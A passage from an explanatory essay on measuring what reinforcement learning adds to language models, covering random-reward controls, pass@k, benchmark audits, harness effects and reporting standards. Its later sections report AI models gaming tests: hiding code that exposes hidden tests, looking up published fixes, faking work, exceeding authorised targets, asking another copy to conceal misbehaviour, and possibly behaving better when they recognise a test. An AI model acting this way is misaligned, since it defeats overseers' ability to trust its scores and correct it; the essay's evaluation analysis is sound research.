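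r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

where a is the model's answer and b the true one. (The paper adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid division by zero.) If b is 8,586, an answer of 8,586.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 8,600 about 0.5.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. Correct rewards raised its score steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded on the ten-step problems. Reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance.

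The experiment shows that random rewards do not improve Qwen at every kind of mathematics. It gives weaker evidence that recall caused the gains on MATH-500, because the two tests differ in more than contamination. A habit such as planning a solution in code might help with a competition problem but do little to make long decimals more accurate.

Fresh competition problems are a closer comparison. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on LiveMathBench rose slightly whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and that the gains came on the same questions each time. They suspect that training taught the model to lay out its solutions better.

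They also looked for signs of recall inside the network. As Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, the MATH-500 answers became more predictable to it, while the problems and answers taken together became less predictable. For Llama, both became less predictable. Copying internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one suggested that retrieval of the answer begins in layers 18 to 20. Strengthening or weakening particular neurons there raised or lowered performance on the contaminated benchmarks.

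This is good evidence that a retrieval mechanism exists, but it does not show how much of the gain comes from recall. Yan and colleagues counted as leaked every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes the explanation they were testing. Minerva Math was one of the two benchmarks they chose for large gains, yet Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could complete the wording of only one problem in 272 there. The model might remember the answers without the wording of the questions, but the completion test provides no evidence of that.

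### What training can reach without being told the answers

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards produced large gains on school-style arithmetic problems. The problems were newly generated, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the gains. The model was OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout its training.

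One experiment compared two copies of a model. The first came from the end of pre-training, when the model had read mostly web text, and the second from slightly later, after the developers had switched to selected, task-focused data. Each copy wrote a set of responses, and a coin toss decided the reward for each response. Both copies then trained on both sets with the same rewards, 16 times each.

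| Responses written by | Copy that trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Accuracy after the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from exactly the same responses and rewards. Chen and colleagues' explanation, that better models write fewer wrong responses, can't account for that difference. The evidence is uneven, though. The second row's average of +4.5 points amounts to 72 points across 16 runs, and the best run contributed 66.5 of them. The last row depends less heavily on one run.

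In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens, so there was no mathematics to solve. Some runs kept the instruction to solve the problem and show the reasoning, while others removed it. Accuracy on real problems started at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs with the instruction, but never rose above 23% without it. The instruction alone can apparently prompt behaviour that chance rewards then strengthen.

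They explain these results with "reachability", the highest average score that a permitted set of training methods can produce from a given model within a fixed budget. Training with random rewards is one such method, so its average gain is a lower bound on the reachable gain. Random rewards provide no information about correctness, because training never uses the answer key, and replacing the key with any other would leave the likelihood of every training run unchanged. Picking the best of 16 runs by test score does use the key, so only the averages support this interpretation.

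How much rewards helped also depended on the model's stage of training. Early in pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of pre-training, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards added 4.3. Shortly after pre-training ended, random rewards added 26.8 points.

This account does not explain what random rewards change inside a model. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only learn to choose its words more reliably. The account also does not predict which models will respond. Across twelve saved copies from the later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

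A developer can use random rewards as a control without knowing why they raise scores. If a model judge's rewards raise a test score by 12 points on average and coin-toss rewards raise it by 9, about 3 points can be attributed to the judge's verdicts. But the comparison needs several runs of each kind. In the experiment where random rewards added 26.8 points on average, four of the eight runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, while the other four gained little in total. A single control run could have suggested either that random rewards work very well or that they do nothing.

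### Measuring what a model can solve in many attempts

The random-reward control shows what correctness information adds to a score. It does not show whether the trained model can solve problems that were previously beyond it. Researchers usually test that with pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

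In practice p is unknown. A developer samples n attempts, at least as many as k, counts the c correct ones and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct attempts out of 10 and k = 3, it is 56/120, so pass@3 is 53%. Putting the observed 20% into the first formula would give 49%, and that shortcut is too low on average. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

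Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and training makes the model reliable on one but unable to solve the other.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one attempt | 2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Trained, one attempt | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Untrained, 256 attempts | 99.4% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Trained, 256 attempts | 100% | 0% | 50% |

After training, average pass@1 rises twentyfold while average pass@256 falls by almost half. The untrained model overtakes the trained one at 48 attempts. GRPO can easily produce this pattern. With eight attempts per problem, the untrained model fails all eight on problem B 92% of the time, and when it does, B contributes nothing to the update. The updates for problem A may also weaken the behavior that occasionally solved B.

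### When untrained models catch up

The debate over whether reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities began in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by Yue, Chen and colleagues. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers or passing tests. The tasks covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, and most of the models were from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

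The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva Math, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. In one run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Chae and colleagues later saw a similar crossover in self-play, but it was not statistically significant.

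Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms and got similar results. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped only slightly, and making the trained model's outputs as varied as the untrained model's did not close the gap. By contrast, a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its starting version at every k.

They conclude that this kind of training makes the model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach but adds no new reasoning. They report that the untrained model also solved nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved. They also found that the untrained model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's responses, but this test covered only two problems with 16 responses each.

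By contrast, Wu and colleagues found that training with correct rewards raised Qwen's average score on RandomCalculation above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. However, many of the curves in the other experiment crossed at far more than 16 attempts.

### Lucky guesses and the choice of k

A correct answer counts towards pass@k even if the reasoning behind it is wrong, so a model is more likely to pass by guessing when it has many attempts. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024 attempts.

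Yue and colleagues checked whether models were guessing by reading their responses to problems they solved in less than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the untrained model did for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing therefore does not explain most of the untrained models' success, though the AIME sample is very small.

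Earlier sections described many wrong programs that pass every test. This weakens Yue and colleagues' view that guessing is nearly impossible in programming because the code must pass every test. If a model never solves a task but 1% of its attempts pass the tests anyway, its pass@256 is 92%. This error favours the model with more varied outputs, usually the untrained one.

The choice of k matters just as much, because with enough attempts any model would solve every problem by chance. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are realistic numbers. Whether a problem is "within the model's ability" therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed. If training raises the chance of success per attempt from one in a million to 60%, the problem will appear newly solved at pass@256, even though the untrained model would almost certainly solve it in ten million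 attempts.

### Problems gained and problems lost

Later papers reported more favourable results. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which longer, carefully controlled training widened the range of problems models could solve, and other work that found better results when it graded the reasoning as well as the answer.

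Their own method addresses the problems that GRPO cannot learn from because every attempt fails. They first sample 256 attempts per training problem to find those the policy very rarely or never solves. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 of these problems, and the policy learns to imitate the solutions before training with ordinary GRPO. They run the whole procedure three times.

Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary GRPO. The effect of ordinary GRPO varied widely between models, raising pass@256 on all three benchmarks for Qwen3-8B and lowering it on all three for Llama.

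Averages also hide which problems changed. The losses below follow from the paper's counts of problems that stayed unsolved in 256 attempts.

| Starting model | Unsolved before | Gained | Lost | Unsolved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86 | 53 | 5 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 15 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 29 | 2 | 44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 170 | 90 | 21 | 101 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 161 | 39 | 6 | 128 |
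| Total | 538 | 226 | 38 | 350 |

Some problems will change category by chance. A model that solves a problem in 0.4% of attempts has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so it could easily count as solved in one measurement and unsolved in the next. If training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many losses as gains. There were 226 gains and 38 losses, so most of the improvement must have another cause.

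That cause may not be better reasoning. Qwen3-8B's starting score on MATH-500 was 20.3% with one attempt, compared with 49.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A score this low suggests that many responses were cut off or had the wrong format, so the model may have gained some problems by learning to finish its answers properly. The counts of unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also disagree with its benchmark scores. The counts fell from 86 to 38, but the scores imply a drop from 53 to 42.

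Even if the gains are real, they don't contradict Yue and colleagues, who found that learning from a stronger model's solutions extends what a model can solve. Cai and colleagues compare their full method with ordinary GRPO, which doesn't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the reinforcement learning that followed.

### When reliability becomes an ability

A high pass@256 is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A benchmark has an answer key for this, but a person with a new question usually doesn't. An agent that sends emails or issues refunds can't try a task 256 times and keep the best result.

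In longer tasks, reliability on each step can also determine whether a model can do the task at all. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and training raises the success rate per step from 50% to 95%. A test that allows several attempts at each step would show no new capability, since the untrained model gets each step right within a few attempts. But its chance of completing the whole task is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is only 22%. The trained model completes the task about 60% of the time.

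## What must a held-out evaluation hold out?

Random-reward controls and pass@k both compare scores on a test, so any flaw in the test carries over into the conclusion. Developers usually protect a test by holding out some of the tasks. But training can also fit a policy to the task generator, the judge and the simulated tools, which all stay the same when developers hold out only tasks.

### A scale of independence

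| What the test uses | Explanation it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the same generator | The policy memorised its training tasks | Narrow or faulty tasks; exploitation of the judge |
| Tasks from another generator | The policy learned one generator's habits | Exploitation of the judge; mistakes common to both generators |
| A judge that played no part in training | The policy learned tricks that only the training judge accepts | Tricks that fool both judges |
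| Answers checked by running code or by people | The policy learned to persuade models | Incomplete tests, wrong answer keys, recall of published answers |
| Questions written after the model's training | The policy recalls the answers | Faulty questions; looking up answers during the test |
| Work in a real setting | The policy succeeds only in simulated conditions | Cheating; chance, because such tests are usually small |

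An evaluation's strength in one respect does not make up for a weakness in another. Su's false gain appeared on a public benchmark that the training judge graded, and even a separate judge scored the self-praising refusals too highly.

A developer can find the source of a gain by changing the generator and the judge separately. Suppose the training judge measures a gain of 20 points on new tasks from the training generator and 18 on tasks from another generator, while people who check the same answers find gains of 13 and 5. Then 7 of the 20 points were false credit, and most of the real gain was specific to the training generator. The training judge's scores alone make nearly all of the gain seem to carry over, because a trick that fools the judge works on tasks from any generator.

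In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a gain depends on familiar tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to call tools when its input contained disturbances such as typing errors or duplicate tools. They then tested it on tasks in which tools had misleading names and descriptions. A model trained on clean data got 18.8% of these tasks right. Training on other kinds of disturbance raised this to 23.0%, and including misleading descriptions in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%. Only 4.2 points of the 11.5-point gain remained when the training data excluded the kind of disturbance in the test.

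None of these steps replaces pass@k for distinguishing a new ability from more reliable use of an old one. Not every claim needs all of these steps. A claim about familiar environments needs only new tasks, but a broader claim needs outside benchmarks, such as the three that Agent World Model used.

### Two coding benchmarks that failed their audits

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, although the benchmark seems well protected, because people wrote its bug reports and fixes and a computer runs the tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the company's decision.

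OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description did not mention. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower, because OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for a strong model. If no model could honestly pass the 82 faulty tasks, which make up 16.4% of the benchmark, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best model had already reached 80.9%.

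However, models can pass some of these tasks by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had such a parameter.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three, including models from Anthropic and Google, reproduced the original fix or exact wording from some of the tasks. GPT-5 could see the fix while asking questions, but a second model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. The examples show that models have memorised parts of the benchmark, but not how much this raises their scores.

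OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Success on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Both counts leave out any faulty tasks the filter missed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

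The best model's score of 80.3% means it solved 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by the first count and 482 by the engineers' count. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the engineers'. Some of these probably had tests that accept incomplete fixes, which the engineers found to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Models may have passed others by guessing what the tests required or by finding the published fix. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

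Impossible tasks reduce the measured gain. If 30% of tasks are impossible, a 10-point gain on the remaining tasks is measured as 7 points overall. Tasks that a policy can pass by recalling or looking up the answer may produce a measured gain even if the policy has not improved at programming.

### The software around the model

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes observations to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls what the model can remember from earlier steps. In September 2026, changing the harness shifted one model's score by more than 35 points.

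ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules an agent must work out by playing. Scores depend on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses on the same day. In the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long conversations.

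| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from runs with different reasoning effort as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores differ by 35.9 points.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including The Next Web's own, according to its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so Astra's lead in that harness was 54.9 points, not 92.1.

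OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games also rose, from 13.3% to 38.3%, when the harness let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI argues that its models learn to work this way in training, so a generic harness understates what they can do. The company has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion. ARC Prize now reports both scores, because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools.

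Measuring the effect of training requires testing the model in the same harness before and after. But if that is also the training harness, the trained model will have learned its conventions, while the starting model may lose points by misunderstanding them. Testing both models in a second harness shows whether the gain depends on the training harness.

### How to count an attempt that cheated

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time that skilled people need for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, its estimate of the time horizon depended mostly on how it counted cheating. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests.

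| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes it could. Excluding those attempts avoids both assumptions, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affected the estimate.

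The rule for scoring cheating attempts can also distort a comparison of results before and after training. Suppose a model honestly solves 50 of 100 tasks, fails 45 and cheats on 5. After training, it honestly solves 50, fails 30 and cheats on 20. Its score stays at 50% if cheating counts as failure and rises from 55% to 70% if cheating counts as success. If cheating attempts are left out, the score rises from 53% to 63%. A report should therefore give the number of cheating attempts as well as the score.

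Blocking the shortcut and testing again is better than choosing among these rules. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, describes such a test by Cursor, the developer of a coding tool. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the fix in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor hid the projects' histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the 63% refers to the same run, counting every lookup as a failure would have given a score of 32%. The model could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer, though it may have remembered some answers from training.

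Test designers can remove some shortcuts in advance. When METR (2026) revised the task collection in January, it changed or dropped tasks that were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored. Five months later, Sol found further ways to cheat on the revised tasks.

Rates of cheating depend on the test as well as the model. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports an 11% rate for Claude Opus 5.5 on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. The same model's rate was 4.1% on a test by the security company Gray Swan, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes reduce cheating.

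### From simulated tools to real ones

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, borrow a measure from robotics:

gap = score in simulation − score in the real environment

If training raises the simulated score by 12 points and the gap between the simulated and real scores grows from 10 points to 16, the real score rises by only 6 points. A developer therefore has to measure the gap before and after training.

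Zhou and colleagues approximate real conditions by altering clean tests. They took 199 tasks from five benchmarks and created 3,522 altered versions, using 22 kinds of disturbance that users or researchers had reported in practice. Across 21 models, typing errors and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, while duplicate or similar tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20. Accuracy fell by about 30 points on average when the first tool call returned an error, such as a timeout, and by about 40 when the information about tools was misleading.

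The results include three models trained with ToolRL, a GRPO method that rewards correct tool names and parameters. Subtracting the reported losses from the scores on clean tasks gives each model's accuracy after an error.

| Model | Clean tasks | After an error in the first call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 57.3% | 36.8% |
| The same with ToolRL | 70.4% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.8% | 34.4% |
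| The same with ToolRL | 62.8% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| The same with ToolRL | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| The same with ToolRL on disturbed data | 64.3% | 41.2% |

All three ToolRL models did better than their untrained versions on clean tasks and slightly worse after an error. The losses are small enough that chance could explain them, but nothing suggests that the gains carried over to tasks with errors. A developer who tested only on clean tasks would have reported a 13-point improvement for the smallest model.

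Training on disturbed data raised accuracy after a tool error by 8.9 points over ordinary ToolRL, even though the training data contained no such errors. Zhou and colleagues think the model became more persistent. It gave up without making another call in 240 of the 1,194 tests, compared with 380 for ordinary ToolRL, although it made slightly more wrong calls. But this test probably favours persistence more than real work does. A model gets full credit for calling the right tool again after any error, including a refusal of access, which a real service would probably repeat.

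Changing the language of users' requests can reverse a ranking of models. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which users made requests in several languages but the tools expected English values. For requests in English, Qwen3-Next-80B made errors in 5.5% of cases and GPT-5 in 13.5%. For requests in Chinese, Qwen3-Next-80B made errors in 46.5% of cases and GPT-5 in 28.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in its fields in Chinese.

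Altered tests still have answer keys, which much real work lacks. The Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index tests agents on the kind of freelance projects that clients post online. IT Brew reports that the best agents completed 2.5% of them in late 2025 and about 20% a year later. This is strong evidence of progress outside synthetic tasks, although some agents cheated, for example by using an image generator to fake a 3D rendering.

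METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers rated the designs. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Gains on tasks that a program can check may therefore be weak evidence of ability at work that depends on judgement.

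### When a model recognises a test

Synthetic settings often contain signs that they are artificial, such as invented company names or code that nobody has used. A model that detects these signs may behave better than it would in real use, and the test would then understate how often the model cheats.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures how easily a model can spot an evaluation. It uses Petri, a system in which one model sets up a situation to test another. The tested model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was told to repair a program without changing its tests, which were impossible to pass. A judge then compared the record of each evaluation with records of real coding sessions and said which was real. The realism win rate is how often the judge picked the evaluation as real. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge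 could not tell them apart.

The rate was 4.6% when Petri generated everything itself and 32.8% when it could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat significantly more or less in the more realistic tests. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more, but the estimate is very uncertain.

This result is only mildly reassuring because, at 32.8%, the judge still recognised the test two times out of three. The experiment therefore does not show how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain. Realistic materials also helped less in unusual situations. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, a more detailed script brought the rate to 15.0%, and real materials added only 4.3 points.

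Sonnet 4.5 confidently labelled some real coding sessions as tests, so a model labelling a session as a test doesn't prove that the session is unrealistic. Comparing records in pairs partly avoids this problem, because the judge has to choose one of the two.

### Separating a gain from chance

Suppose a model solves 40% of 500 tasks before training and 44% after it. If the two scores came from separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

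√(0.40 × 0.60 / 500 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 500) = 3.1 points

The gain of 4 points is then 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. But both models attempted the same tasks, and tasks with the same result both times say nothing about which model is better. Only the changes matter. If the trained model solved 60 tasks that the starting model had failed and failed 40 that it had solved, then

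(60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2.0 standard errors

That is borderline evidence. An exact calculation gives a 5.7% chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if gains and losses were equally likely.

The strength of the evidence from a 4-point gain depends on how many tasks were gained and lost. With 25 tasks gained and 5 lost, the gain is 3.7 standard errors. With 130 gained and 110 lost, it is only 1.3, so pairing no longer helps. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a report gives only the two percentages.

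The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, which is often wrong for machine-made tasks. If the 500 tasks come from 50 environments with ten tasks each, one new skill may solve several tasks in the same environment. If the changes within an environment have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, and the result drops from 2.0 standard errors to 1.2. Zhou and colleagues report margins of about 1.6 points for accuracy on disturbed tasks, which is what 3,522 independent results would give. Their tasks are variations on 199 originals, so the real margins are probably wider.

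### Why one training run is not enough

Adding test tasks makes a trained model's score more precise but does not show whether the training method would work again. Task order and the random choice of words vary between runs, and GRPO can amplify small early differences. In an extreme example from Gupta and Joshi, five of ten identical runs collapsed.

Suppose five runs of the same method produce gains of 7, 6, 4, 1 and −1 points. The average and standard deviation are both 3.4, so the standard error is 3.4 / √5 = 1.5. With five runs, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average, from −0.8 to 7.6 points. A developer who published only the first run would have reported a 7-point gain for a method whose average effect may be zero.

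Choosing a checkpoint by its test score creates a false gain even within a single run. If 20 checkpoints are all exactly as good as the starting model, and the difference between any two scores has a standard error of 2 points, as in the paired example, the highest-scoring checkpoint will on average score about 2.6 points above the starting model. Picking the best of 20 prompts, reward functions or judges by test score has the same effect.

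The developer should choose a checkpoint using a separate validation set and then run the test once. Zhou and colleagues used 79 validation examples to choose theirs. With so few examples, they may have missed the best checkpoint, but their choice did not inflate the test score. A public benchmark is no longer held out once a developer has used it many times to decide what to change, even if the model never trained on its questions.

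### What a report should contain

In October 2026 Gupta and Joshi proposed a reporting protocol based on their survey. Most of the surveyed studies involved mathematics, and 44 of the 46 that trained a policy used a Qwen model. The protocol therefore needs additions for agents trained in machine-generated environments.

| Subject | Gupta and Joshi's protocol | Additions for machine-made environments |
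|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Identity, version and settings; the test's grader listed separately | Harness, tools and internet access; source of the reference answers |
| Verifier errors | FPR and FNR, or J, at the start and end of training; results of attempts to fool the verifier | Share of tasks that are possible; error rate among tasks selected for difficulty |
| Training | A reference reward beside the training reward; final and best checkpoints; variation between runs | Rule for choosing the checkpoint; number of separate environments |
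| Evaluation | Several model families; random and format rewards; new questions; a test for recall; pass@k; results per problem | Tasks gained and lost; number of cheating attempts and the score under each rule; results from a second harness |
| Data | Audited answers; published verdicts and code | A random sample of full attempts |

Developers already publish some of this information. The technical reports on DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiMo-V2.6 describe how their developers built environments and combined rewards, and the MiMo-V2.6 report includes an example of reward hacking. OpenAI's two benchmark audits give each sample's size, how the company selected it and how many people reviewed it, so readers can interpret the percentages. Those audits cover public tests, but assessing a training gain requires the same information about the judge and environments used in training.

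Such details matter for safety decisions as well as rankings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three GPT-5.6 models in the company's High category for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but places none in that category for AI self-improvement. OpenAI says evaluation results inform such decisions.

METR, an outside evaluator, supplied much of the useful detail about reward hacking in Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and told it about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR published the three time horizons and its definition of cheating, and disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

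In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without product safeguards, and Astra never did. Interpreting Astra's result requires knowing whether it also ran without safeguards and how many attempts it made, since 0 out of 100 is still consistent with a true rate of about 3%. Astra might also have recognised the test. METR had raised that possibility in its post on Sol, writing that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could make it more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.
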